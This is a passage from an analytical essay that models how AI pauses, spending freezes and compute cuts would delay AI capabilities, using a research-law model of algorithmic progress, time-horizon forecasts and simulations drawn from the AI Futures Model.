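The way a pause ends also affects g′. A ceiling on training runs can expire on a fixed date, end when some condition is met, be struck down by a court, or be lifted by a government worried about a rival. AI Impacts suggests planning in advance what follows a ceiling, perhaps by raising the limit gradually. If a regulator lets the effective compute of the largest runs grow by 1.5 OOM a year, and companies would otherwise have grown faster, the 1.5 row of the table applies.

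If the later limit is below the baseline rate, the delay keeps growing after the pause. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 proposal, would have limited the growth of training runs to 0.2 OOM a year until 2050, against a trend of about 0.5. Each OOM would then take five years instead of two, so the delay would grow by three years for each OOM. The proposal's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The limit started from 10^24 FLOP in 2022, so a run of GPT-4's estimated size, 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would not have been allowed until March 2029.

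The comparison understates how strict the target is, because the target counts a major algorithmic improvement as extra FLOP, while the trend of 0.5 OOM a year covers computation alone. Against the illustrative baseline of 1.0 OOM a year in effective compute, each OOM would add four years to the delay. These delays last only as long as the limit does, because companies could keep accumulating chips and better methods while it is in place. One commenter therefore suggested a limit slightly above the growth rate of hardware, which would let the overhang close slowly.

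### When spending would have stopped growing anyway

So far, the baseline has grown at a constant rate. But if spending is approaching a ceiling, a freeze may only postpone growth that would have ended soon anyway. Suppose spending on the illustrative baseline grows by 1.5 OOM over the next three years and then stays flat, while hardware and algorithms keep adding 0.5 OOM a year. If spending is frozen for the first year, it reaches its ceiling in year 4 instead of year 3.

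| End of year | Baseline (OOM above the start) | With a one-year spending freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A capability 3.0 OOM away arrives at the end of year 3 on the baseline and halfway through year 4 after the freeze, a delay of half a year. The delay shrinks to three months for a capability 3.25 OOM away. A capability 3.5 OOM or more away arrives on time, because by then the developer is spending as much as it would have without the freeze.

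*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes the reverse case, in which companies raise their investment early. Even without this, investment would have reached its maximum before AI progress became explosive. The early investment therefore doesn't change when explosive progress begins, provided that it doesn't speed up hardware or software progress. Similarly, if a year-long freeze in spending also slowed chip design or algorithmic research, some delay would remain after spending recovered.

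The ceiling may rise. A commenter on that post pointed out that global spending on AI chips doubles every couple of years, so the money available for training isn't fixed. Doubling every two years is 0.15 OOM a year. If the ceiling in the example rises at that rate and the baseline still reaches it after three years, the paused developer reaches it after about 4.4 years instead of 4. The delay then falls to zero only for capabilities about 3.9 OOM away or more.

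The delay also depends on whether the ceiling is an amount or a date. The example assumes an amount, such as a share of world output. If investors instead stop raising their spending at the end of year 3 regardless of what happened earlier, because a boom has ended, the freeze leaves spending permanently 0.5 OOM lower. Growth is only 0.5 OOM a year by then, so the gap takes a year to close and the long-run delay is twelve months, twice as long as without a ceiling.

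A ceiling on spending lengthens the delay caused by freezing any other input. If algorithms don't improve for the first year, developers lose 0.4 OOM. That shortfall causes a delay of 0.4 years when growth is 1.0 OOM a year, but 0.8 years once spending has levelled off and growth has halved. If the ceiling is a fixed amount, a temporary spending freeze therefore doesn't delay distant capabilities at all, while a year without algorithmic research delays them by twice as much as usual.

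Whether this matters for a real estimate depends on when the ceiling comes. A comment on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* describes the present as a transition between two steady states. Spending on machine learning is rising from a small share of all computing to a much larger one. After that, compute for machine learning will grow only as fast as computing in general. By Epoch AI's range for the maximum cost of a training run, that could happen between 2027 and 2031. For any capability due in the 2030s, an analyst should therefore calculate the delay with and without a ceiling.

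### Mistakes that change the answer

The formula is short enough that most errors come from the numbers an analyst puts into it.

Treating a frozen input as if it were still growing makes the estimated delay too short. The AI Futures Project's first option for pacing companies would require them to spend all their compute on inference. They could still earn revenue and buy chips, so spending and hardware would keep growing, but they couldn't run experiments. An analyst who sees growing budgets and enters u = 1.0 gets no long-run delay. If algorithmic progress stops, u is 0.6 and the delay is almost five months.

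The opposite error is to count postponed spending as frozen. If investors hold back for a year and then supply everything they would have supplied, spending returns to its baseline when the pause ends, and the long-run delay is zero, not 0.5 years. The delay depends on each input's level after the pause compared with its baseline, so its growth during the pause can be misleading.

The baseline rate of algorithmic growth is the better default during a spending freeze. Some analysts might raise it because staff who no longer work on larger runs could work on better methods instead. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 OOM a year would cut the delay from 0.5 to 0.3 years, but AI Impacts finds such a speedup implausible. Research staff don't move so easily between the two kinds of work, and a laboratory that could have made much faster algorithmic progress would probably have been doing so already.

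Hardware progress is easy to count twice, because published figures often give the growth of training compute, which already includes better chips. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* separates investment from hardware by division. Compute grew 5-fold a year between 2010 and 2022 and hardware improved 1.4-fold a year, so investment grew by 5/1.4, or about 3.6-fold. In orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, that is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. If algorithms add 0.4, a one-year spending freeze causes a delay of 0.55/(0.55 + 0.15 + 0.4) = 0.50 years. Treating the whole 0.70 as spending and adding hardware again gives 0.70/(0.70 + 0.15 + 0.4) = 0.56 years. The error is about three weeks here, but it grows with the length of the pause and the rate of hardware progress.

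Confusing the delay when a pause ends with the long-run delay causes larger errors. On the day a one-year pause ends, the best released system may be a full year behind the baseline, even if the pause restricted only run size. Reporting that year as the effect of the pause overstates the delay to capabilities due much later, but the long-run figure understates the delay to the next system, which is what a company with a close rival cares about. Gan's paper on risk ceilings separates the two by defining the "lead used" as the largest delay at any milestone, since a rival could overtake at any level of capability. In its scenario, twelve-month pauses that begin in month 1.5 and month 10 use 11.98 and 11.97 months of lead. In the earlier example of a pause at the very start, the end of the scenario slips by only about five months.

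Gan's laboratory keeps all its compute growth, so it matches the first row of the table, where the long-run delay is zero. The delay approaches zero slowly because the laboratory has to make up lost research instead of jumping back to the baseline. By Gan's formula for the final delay, if the full-speed scenario lasts 36 months instead of 18, the same pause delays its end by about two months. The final delay is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far away the capability is.

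Some estimates assume that developers can use the whole backlog at once, which means an unlimited g′. Under that assumption, the spending freeze delays a capability 0.5 OOM away by six months, but at g′ = 1.5 the delay is ten months. Neither figure includes the time a training run takes. If developers have to start from scratch when a one-year pause ends and the first run takes three months, a capability that was due one month into the pause arrives 15 months after the pause began. That is a delay of 14 months, which is longer than the pause.

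Part of the backlog may never become usable. AI Impacts describes an extreme case in which spending on runs much larger than any previous one brings almost no benefit, and expects the real outcome to fall between that and full use. The formula still applies if u includes only the growth that developers can eventually use. Suppose that after a one-year spending freeze, developers can use 0.3 OOM of the 0.5 OOM that hardware and algorithms have added. The long-run delay is then 0.7 years, and the recovered fraction is 0.3.

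## Letting algorithmic progress depend on compute

The calculations so far assume that algorithms improve by 0.4 OOM a year whether or not developers get more chips. But researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, and if a pause stops compute from growing, they can't run more or larger ones. If keeping up the same pace of improvement takes more and more experiments, progress will slow during such a pause, and the delay will be longer than the simple formula gives.

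### The research law

Economists have a standard equation for this, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain economic growth. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker apply it to AI:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experiment compute, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. The constant θ only sets the scale.

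The exponent λ is the elasticity of research to compute. If λ is 0.4, a developer that doubles its experiment compute improves its algorithms about 1.3 times as fast (2^0.4). Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter".

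The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in the growth rate of algorithms, g, which is dA/dt divided by A:

g = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of compute can support. If β is 0, earlier progress doesn't affect the growth rate, and a developer with frozen compute keeps improving its algorithms at a constant rate, as in the simple formula. If β were negative, each improvement would make the next one easier, and progress would accelerate without new chips.

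The evidence favours a positive β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady improvement has required more and more research effort. It also cites studies of software and AI algorithms, which likewise find that past progress doesn't speed up later progress enough to sustain an acceleration.

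### Steady growth

Suppose experiment compute grows at a constant rate e. Taking logarithms of the equation for g and differentiating gives

growth rate of g = λe − βg

If g is below λe/β, it rises, and if g is above that value, it falls. Algorithmic growth therefore settles at

g = (λ/β) × e

On the illustrative baseline, spending and hardware together raise compute by 0.6 OOM a year. If experiment compute grows at that rate too, while algorithms improve by 0.4 OOM a year, λ/β is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same relation but estimate the ratio at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They doubt that this still holds. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing much faster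 than threefold a year.

An analyst can estimate the ratio λ/β from growth rates, but not λ and β separately. The ratio is enough to calculate how fast algorithms improve in the long run, but calculating what happens during a freeze also requires β.

### Freezing experiment compute

If E stops growing, e is zero and the equation for g becomes

dg/dt = −βg²

Dividing both sides by −g² turns this into a statement about 1/g, which rises by β every year. If g₀ is the growth rate when the freeze begins, then after T years

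g = g₀ ÷ (1 + βg₀T)

Adding up this growth over the whole freeze gives the total improvement in algorithms, in natural logarithms:

ln(A at the end ÷ A at the start) = (1/β) × ln(1 + βg₀T)

The formula uses growth in natural logarithms, which is growth in OOM multiplied by 2.303, so the baseline's 0.4 OOM a year becomes g₀ = 0.92. With β = 1, the growth rate falls from 0.92 to 0.48 over a one-year freeze, or from 0.40 to 0.21 OOM a year. Algorithms improve by ln(1.92) = 0.65 during that year, which is 0.28 OOM, compared with 0.4 OOM under the simple formula.

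The one-year gain is not very sensitive to β, falling from 0.33 OOM if β is 0.5 to 0.23 OOM if β is 2. The loss is much greater over longer freezes. With β = 1, five years of frozen compute produce 0.75 OOM of algorithmic progress, compared with 2.0 OOM on the baseline. Progress never stops, but each further OOM takes ten times as long as the one before.

### When compute starts growing again

What happens after the freeze is easiest to follow with A^β instead of A. Under the research law,

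d(A^β)/dt = βθE^λ

so A^β is a running total of research effort. Set A to 1 at the start of the freeze. By the end, after T years at constant effort, A^β has reached 1 + βg₀T.

Now let E grow again at its old rate from its frozen level. On the baseline, algorithms were growing at their steady rate, so λe equals βg₀ and research effort, E^λ, grows at the rate βg₀. Over the next s years it therefore adds e^(βg₀s) − 1 to the running total (here e is the base of natural logarithms, 2.718). The total becomes

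A^β = e^(βg₀s) + βg₀T

If algorithms had also stood still during the freeze, only the first term would be there. The second term is the head start that researchers gained by working through the freeze. As a lead over that standstill path, in natural logarithms, it is worth

(1/β) × ln(1 + βg₀T × e^(−βg₀s))

At s = 0 this lead equals the gain during the freeze, and it shrinks as s grows. During the freeze, researchers find improvements they would otherwise have found later with more compute. When the freeze ends, they face harder problems with only as much compute as they had before it, so algorithms improve more slowly than 0.4 OOM a year until compute has grown enough to match the difficulty.

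The table gives the delays from a one-year freeze with β = 1. Training compute and experiment compute freeze together, and developers may apply new algorithms to training runs of the frozen size. Each delay is for the capability that developers reach at that time.

| Years since the freeze ended | Algorithms' remaining lead (OOM) | Delay if compute resumes from its frozen level (years) | Delay if compute returns at once to its baseline (years) |
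|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Long run | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The simple formula gave a delay of 0.6 years for a one-year freeze on spending and hardware. Under the research law, algorithms fall behind along with compute, so the delay is about 0.7 years for capabilities due soon after the freeze and rises to a full year for those due much later. This reverses the usual pattern, in which later capabilities are delayed less.

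The last column describes a pause in which developers keep buying chips but are not allowed to use the additional ones until it ends. When the pause ends, algorithms are 0.12 OOM behind the baseline, having gained 0.28 OOM instead of 0.4. Research effort then returns to its baseline level, so A^β stays behind by a fixed amount. Because A^β keeps growing, the shortfall in OOMs becomes negligible within two years.

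Most cases fall between these two. In a spending freeze, better chips still add 0.1 OOM of compute during the year, which leaves compute 0.5 OOM behind when growth resumes. The long-run delay under the research law is that shortfall divided by the growth rate of compute:

long-run delay = compute shortfall ÷ growth rate of compute

For the spending freeze, this gives a delay of 0.5 ÷ 0.6 years, or ten months, compared with six from the simple formula. At the current central estimates, it gives 0.54 ÷ 0.71 years, or nine months, compared with a little over four. The calculation no longer includes the growth rate of algorithms, which is the least certain input, but it assumes that algorithmic progress follows compute.

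### Testing the law on time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues used the law to forecast how a slowdown in compute would affect time horizons. They assume that the time horizon, Y, depends only on effective training compute, so that Y = F(A × C), where C is training compute and F is some smooth function. They also assume that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic research. Under that assumption, extra labour, human or artificial, can't speed up research by itself, so a software-only intelligence explosion is impossible. They acknowledge this and say that their model holds only until such an explosion begins, if one does.

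The proof takes three steps:

1. Differentiating ln Y gives growth in Y = γ × (growth in C + growth in A). The factor γ is the elasticity of the time horizon to training compute.
2. In steady growth, A grows at λ/β times the rate of experiment compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, this becomes growth in Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in R&D compute.
3. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Since λ and β are constants, γ must have been constant too.

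If γ stays constant, time horizons grow in proportion to compute.

The third step relies on an observation that other models could also explain. Time horizons and compute would both have grown steadily even if algorithms had improved at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to compute. The claim that slower compute growth causes slower algorithmic progress comes from the research law, which the paper assumes at the outset.

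Their experiment tests whether γ is constant. They used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models within each family have nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of training compute. They measured time horizons for the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other time horizons from benchmark scores. They fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark. Training compute explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation in time horizons.

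The fit flattened among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest models with too little data for their size. The paper therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss. This raised the R² to 0.949. The slope was 0.454, so ten times more training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer.

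The fit is a straight line over four orders of magnitude, which is reasonable support for a constant γ, although the data come from only two families and the authors don't consider them decisive. The fit isn't evidence for the research law, because algorithms hardly vary within a family. The paper also uses it to estimate yearly algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

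### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They extended the series to 2030 using OpenAI's spending projections, reported by *The Information*, and assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

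An AI system then completes month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Higher reliability takes longer to achieve, so more of the progress towards it falls in the period of slow growth. Because growth stays low in this scenario, the delay keeps increasing for harder tasks. If compute instead froze temporarily and then grew at its old rate, the delay couldn't exceed the length of the freeze.

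The forecast delay would be much longer if returns to compute flattened. A variant of the model in which γ falls as compute rises fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better (an R² of 0.972). It forecast that week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two. The R² values are too close to choose between the versions, so a five-year difference in the forecast depends on how a few of the largest models performed.

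The paper's data end in 2025, when time horizons were doubling every seven months on METR's trend. The conversion formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts GPT-5's time horizon at about three hours in summer 2025. At that rate, models would have reached 16 hours in early 2027, but the newest models had already done so by May 2026.

This casts doubt on the assumption that time horizons grow at a constant rate, but it doesn't count against the forecast of a slowdown, since compute growth is projected to slow only around 2028. If time horizons began growing faster without a matching increase in compute growth, the forecast's ratio between the two growth rates is too low. With a higher ratio, AI could complete month-long tasks before compute growth slows, in which case the slowdown wouldn't delay that milestone.

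### Using the proportional rule for a pause

The rule that time horizons grow in proportion to compute describes steady growth. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition between growth rates because algorithmic progress gets halfway to its new rate within months. This omission makes little difference for a slowdown lasting many years. But for a one-year freeze, the rule implies no progress, while the full solution gives 0.28 OOM of algorithmic progress with β = 1. At γ = 0.454, that progress alone lengthens the time horizon by about a third during the freeze.

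The rule also depends on training and experiments keeping constant shares of R&D compute. A cap on run size changes the shares, because training compute stops growing while experiment compute keeps growing. Under the research law, algorithms then keep improving at their old rate, just as in the simple formula. Developers might also move compute from training to experiments, but there is little to move. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Moving all of it would increase experiment compute by a ninth, which with λ = 0.4 would speed up research by about 4 per cent.

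In another variant, Whitfill and colleagues model research effort as a combination of compute and staff. They take the weights from an earlier estimate for OpenAI, about two thirds for staff and one third for compute, along with a λ/β of 0.95. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small because compute still affects time horizons directly, through larger training runs, and OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year.

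With the same weights, a one-year freeze in compute alone causes a long-run delay between the two earlier answers. Each OOM of missing compute leaves algorithms 0.95 × 0.33 = 0.31 OOM behind. The freeze removes 0.6 OOM of compute, so it also removes about 0.19 OOM of algorithmic progress, and the total shortfall of 0.79 OOM takes about nine and a half months to close. This assumes companies keep hiring at their old pace. If hiring stops too, which is plausible when the same investors pay for compute and staff, the delay is again a full year.

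The weights are disputed. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, the elasticity of research effort to each input equals that input's share of the budget. By one estimate they cite, researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. That suggests a weight of one third for staff and two thirds for compute, the reverse of the OpenAI estimate. With these weights, the delay is almost twelve months. Both sets of weights are uncertain because no company publishes how it divides its research spending.

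### How much research slows with less compute

Several people have estimated the effect of compute on research more directly, by asking how much slower research would go with some fraction of today's chips. An estimate of this kind converts into an elasticity as follows:

λ = ln(slowdown) ÷ ln(reduction in compute)

In the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, ten times more experiment compute gives 2.5 times more research effort, so a tenfold cut makes research 2.5 times slower. This is an elasticity of 0.40. The value comes from a poll of AI researchers, according to *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post that uses the model to study compute cuts. A forum commenter discussing export controls guesses that with the same human researchers and a fifth of the compute, algorithmic progress would be about half as fast, an elasticity of 0.43.

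A third estimate comes from an argument about China. Archimedes (2025), in *Archimedes's Shortform*, suggested that limiting Chinese labs' chips might speed up global progress, because the labs would focus on efficiency and publish their findings. A commenter, ryan_greenblatt, replied that compute for experiments is one of the main drivers of algorithmic progress, and that focusing on efficiency was unlikely to make up for having less of it. He guessed that AI companies would be about as happy with staff who worked 1.6 times faster as with twice the compute. If the elasticities to staff speed and compute add up to 1, the elasticity to compute is 0.40. He also considered a staff speedup of 1.35 times plausible, which would make it 0.30.

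| Estimate | Trade-off | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | 10 times less compute, 2.5 times slower | 0.40 |
| Forum comment on export controls | 5 times less compute, 2 times slower | 0.43 |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2 times the compute is worth staff 1.35 to 1.6 times faster | 0.30–0.40 |

These figures agree more closely than the evidence warrants. All are judgments by people who read each other's work, and no company has published an experiment that varied its researchers' compute. Gan's pause scenario assumes an elasticity of one half, which is in the same range.

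For a freeze, the elasticity λ affects the delay only through β. If experiment compute is the only input that grows, λ = 0.4 and the baseline rates imply that β is 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 0.6. Algorithms then gain 0.32 OOM during a one-year freeze, and the delay when it ends is 0.68 years, compared with 0.72 when β = 1. The lead also lasts longer, so two years after the freeze the delay is 0.88 years instead of 0.94. If staff numbers also grow, β has to be higher than 0.6 to match the baseline. Even a large error in λ would therefore change the delay from a one-year freeze by only a few weeks. The elasticity matters far more when a pause cuts compute below its current level, because research then slows immediately.

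The law also leaves out ways people could adapt to a freeze. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that plentiful AI labour could probably get much more out of limited compute, for example by designing experiments better and running them at smaller scale. Human staff could do some of this too, and would have more reason to while chips were scarce. An elasticity estimated while compute was growing rapidly may therefore overstate the slowdown during a long freeze.

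### Improvements that need large training runs

The research law treats every algorithmic improvement as equally useful at any scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) found, as Gundlach and colleagues did, that the usefulness of some improvements depends on scale. Josephson's team added several known improvements to a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and measured how much more compute the model would have needed to reach the same loss without each one. Layer normalisation, rotary position embeddings (RoPE) and FlashAttention, which help at any scale, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no training gain in the small one.

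For the Transformer, Josephson cites gains of 10 to 50 times at large scale, and he estimates that compute-dependent improvements like this account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total historical gain. The split is less lopsided in orders of magnitude (OOM), the unit a delay calculation uses. The Transformer's gain is 1.0 to 1.7 OOM, while the techniques that work at any scale give a factor of 3.5, or 0.54 OOM, which is between a quarter and a third of the total for these few techniques. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, techniques that work at any scale supply a factor of 2.6 out of 3,360, or about 12 per cent of the gain in OOM.

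If those shares apply to the illustrative 0.4 OOM a year, algorithms would add only about 0.05 to 0.14 OOM a year to models of a fixed size. How quickly the lost progress returns after the pause depends on whether researchers can discover the other improvements without large runs. If they can, the first large run after the pause can use those improvements, and most of the lost progress returns at once. Otherwise, the loss lasts until researchers have had time to work at the larger scale.

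Tom Davidson, who has modelled AI takeoff, argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, enough to show which methods will work at scale. In a freeze, that reply supports Davidson's conclusion, because developers who keep their chips could still run experiments of that size.

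DeepSeek-V3 comes closest to a real case of algorithmic progress under limited compute. Export controls restricted the Chinese company's access to the best chips, and the model's final training run took 2.8 million GPU hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Josephson takes this as evidence that algorithms can advance on restricted hardware, but he also notes that DeepSeek's most effective methods work best at scale. His own experiments measured only pre-training loss, with the data held fixed, and left out post-training, where experiments often use smaller models.

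Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of scale dependence, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T. If A has already reached T when compute freezes, capability stops improving however good the research is, and a one-year freeze causes a full year's delay. But they also suggest that researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because compute was growing. If so, a freeze would give researchers a reason to look for methods that work at the current size, and past data would understate how much they could find.

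The amount of compute that research needs may also depend on the size of frontier models. In one version of the model in Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the input to research is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. This is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, times a factor for how well it can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Normally both kinds of compute grow together, so the number of experiments stays the same. A freeze that stops the growth of both also leaves the number unchanged. Algorithms would then improve as fast as on the baseline, and the long-run delay from a one-year compute freeze would return to the simple formula's 0.6 years.

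In the same version, a cap on run size could speed up the algorithmic progress it was meant to hold back. After a year in which research compute grows by 0.6 OOM and the largest runs don't grow, a company can run four times as many near-frontier experiments. If the elasticity of 0.4 applies to the number of experiments, research would go about 1.7 times as fast by the end of the year. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's evidence on whether researchers can substitute for experiment compute inconclusive, and add that nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with training runs. On the illustrative baseline, the long-run delay from a one-year compute freeze ranges from 0.6 years to the full year depending on that question alone.

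## Estimating a cut in compute instead of a freeze

A freeze leaves developers with the chips they already use. A stricter pause would leave them with fewer, because a government could order companies to switch chips off or move them to other work. The AI Futures Project's proposal to move all of a company's compute to serving customers would have the same effect on research as unplugging the chips.

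The earlier formulas multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency. This works when compute grows smoothly or stays constant, but when compute drops suddenly, an analyst has to decide which compute has dropped.

### Stock and flow

Shutting down chips reduces the computation a developer uses each year (the flow) but not the computation it has already used on its models (the stock). The developer still has the weights of its best model and can continue training it on the remaining chips.

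On the illustrative baseline, the flow of training compute grows about fourfold a year (0.6 OOM). The stock, meaning all the training compute the developer has ever used, then equals less than nine months of use at the current rate, since 1 ÷ (0.6 × 2.303) is 0.72 years. As long as growth is steady, the stock stays at this multiple of the flow, so it doesn't matter which one an analyst multiplies by algorithmic efficiency. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* multiplies training compute by an algorithmic factor. This causes little error because the paper models slower growth, in which compute never falls.

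The LessWrong post that supplied the elasticity of 0.40 covers the harder case of a sudden tenfold cut in all of a company's R&D compute. The usual takeoff models, including GATE and the AI Futures Model, multiply the total compute used so far by current algorithmic efficiency. Both ways of putting a cut into such a model give wrong results.

Dividing the stock by ten overstates the slowdown. It lowers effective compute by 1.0 OOM on the first day, which erases a year of progress on the illustrative baseline. This treats the company as though it had to retrain its best model with a tenth of the compute, but the cut doesn't undo computation already done.

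The analyst can instead keep the existing stock and let it grow at a tenth of the old rate. The stock then barely changes, while improving algorithms multiply all of it, including computation the company used years before anyone had found the new methods. This understates the slowdown, because a developer has to train with a better method to benefit from it, and after the cut it can do so only a tenth as fast. If software supplies most of AI progress, as the post's author believes, this version implies that a tenfold cut slows progress by about half or less.

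### Weighting each year's computation by that year's algorithms

The post's alternative applies algorithmic efficiency to the flow. Let f be the training computation that a developer spends per year, A its algorithmic efficiency at the time, and Q its accumulated effective compute. Then

dQ/dt = f × A

Q is measured in FLOPs at 2025 efficiency, so one FLOP spent with algorithms three times as efficient as those of 2025 adds three to Q. Later improvements in algorithms don't change how much earlier computation added.

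The rate of progress is the growth rate of Q, which is p = f × A ÷ Q. A tenfold cut in f reduces p tenfold at once. What happens next follows from differentiating p. If f stays constant after the cut and algorithms grow at the rate g,

dp/dt = p × (g − p)

Immediately after the cut, p is usually below g, so p rises. Progress speeds up again until effective compute grows as fast as algorithms do. After that, the two rates move together.

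We can estimate the lasting slowdown by comparing a developer whose compute is frozen with one whose compute is cut k-fold and then frozen. Let r be the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and let the slowdown N be how many times longer the second developer takes to get from one capability level to another. We can derive N in three steps from the last section's formulas for the research law.

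1. Under the research law, g is proportional to research effort divided by A^β. At the same capability level, the ratio of the two developers' growth rates is therefore N = r × (A_cut ÷ A_freeze)^β. The second developer needs better algorithms to reach that level, and so faces harder research problems.
2. Once p equals g, the definition of p gives f × A = g × Q. The two developers have the same Q, while the second has k times less f and N times less g. Its algorithms must therefore be k ÷ N times better.
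3. Substituting this into the first step gives N = r × (k ÷ N)^β, and collecting the Ns on one side gives N^(1+β) = r × k^β.

The result is

N = r^(1/(1+β)) × k^(β/(1+β))

The second step is a slight simplification because it assumes that p settles at g. If research effort is constant, g keeps falling and p settles at (1 + β)g instead. The factor 1 + β is the same for both developers, so it cancels and N doesn't change.

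Suppose a tenfold cut gives N = 6. The developer uses a tenth as much computation per year for six times as many years, or 60 per cent as much in total. It makes up the difference with algorithms 1.67 times as efficient (10 ÷ 6).

N always lies between r and k. If β is very large, algorithms hardly improve whatever the developer does, so progress depends on accumulating computation and N approaches k. If β is close to zero, the developer can make up for missing computation with better algorithms, so only the r-fold reduction in research effort slows progress and N approaches r.

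The table applies the formula to a tenfold cut, with the elasticity of research to compute at three values.

| β | N if the elasticity is 0.3 | N if it is 0.4 | N if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.6 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 1.7 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 5.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 |

With the β of 0.6 from the last section, N is 4.2. If staff numbers have also been growing, β is higher and the slowdown lasts longer. Smaller cuts cause a milder slowdown. With an elasticity of 0.4 and a β of 1.7, halving compute makes progress 1.7 times slower.

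### What the simulations found

The post checks the formula by rebuilding the AI Futures Model around the flow equation and running it many times with parameters drawn from the model's probability distributions. In the median run, a tenfold cut in compute made progress about 6 times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. At an elasticity of 0.4, the formula gives the same interval when β ranges from about 0.3 to 5.

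The slowdown depended little on when the cut came. With all parameters at their medians, it ranged from 5.2 to about 6 across the capability levels at which the author imposed the cut. In a run with the cut two years before Automated Coder, the median was about 5. Automated Coder is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Human researchers still do much of the work before that point, and a cut in compute doesn't remove them, which may explain the smaller figure. The formula is also less reliable that early, because it assumes one elasticity over the whole tenfold range. The author thinks this assumption roughly holds during takeoff, when experiment compute is the main limit on research, but might not hold today.

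The right figure for a pause that begins now depends on when Automated Coder is expected to arrive. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that two of its researchers had moved their median dates earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. Two years before Automated Coder is therefore mid-2026 on Kokotajlo's forecast and mid-2028 on Lifland's. The project later published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. On such dates, a pause starting in late 2026 would fall between the two cases, and any N from 5 to 6 would do.

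Most of the spread from 3.5 to 8 comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving today. If the same growth in research effort produces faster progress, the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly, so β is lower and a developer can replace more of its lost compute with better algorithms. The elasticity is the second most important parameter. The research behind both is thin, because the elasticity comes from a poll and estimates of software progress differ several-fold. The project that built the model also campaigns for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, as Axios reported, and a large N makes such a slowdown look more effective. Nobody has yet reproduced the result with an independent model.

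The simulations also assume that a company cuts experiments, AI research agents and final training in the same proportion. In the formula, k measures the cut in final training and r the cut in research. At an elasticity of 0.4 and β = 1.7, a tenfold cut in final training alone makes progress 4.3 times slower, while a tenfold cut in research compute alone makes it only 1.4 times slower. A company would therefore want to protect its final training runs.

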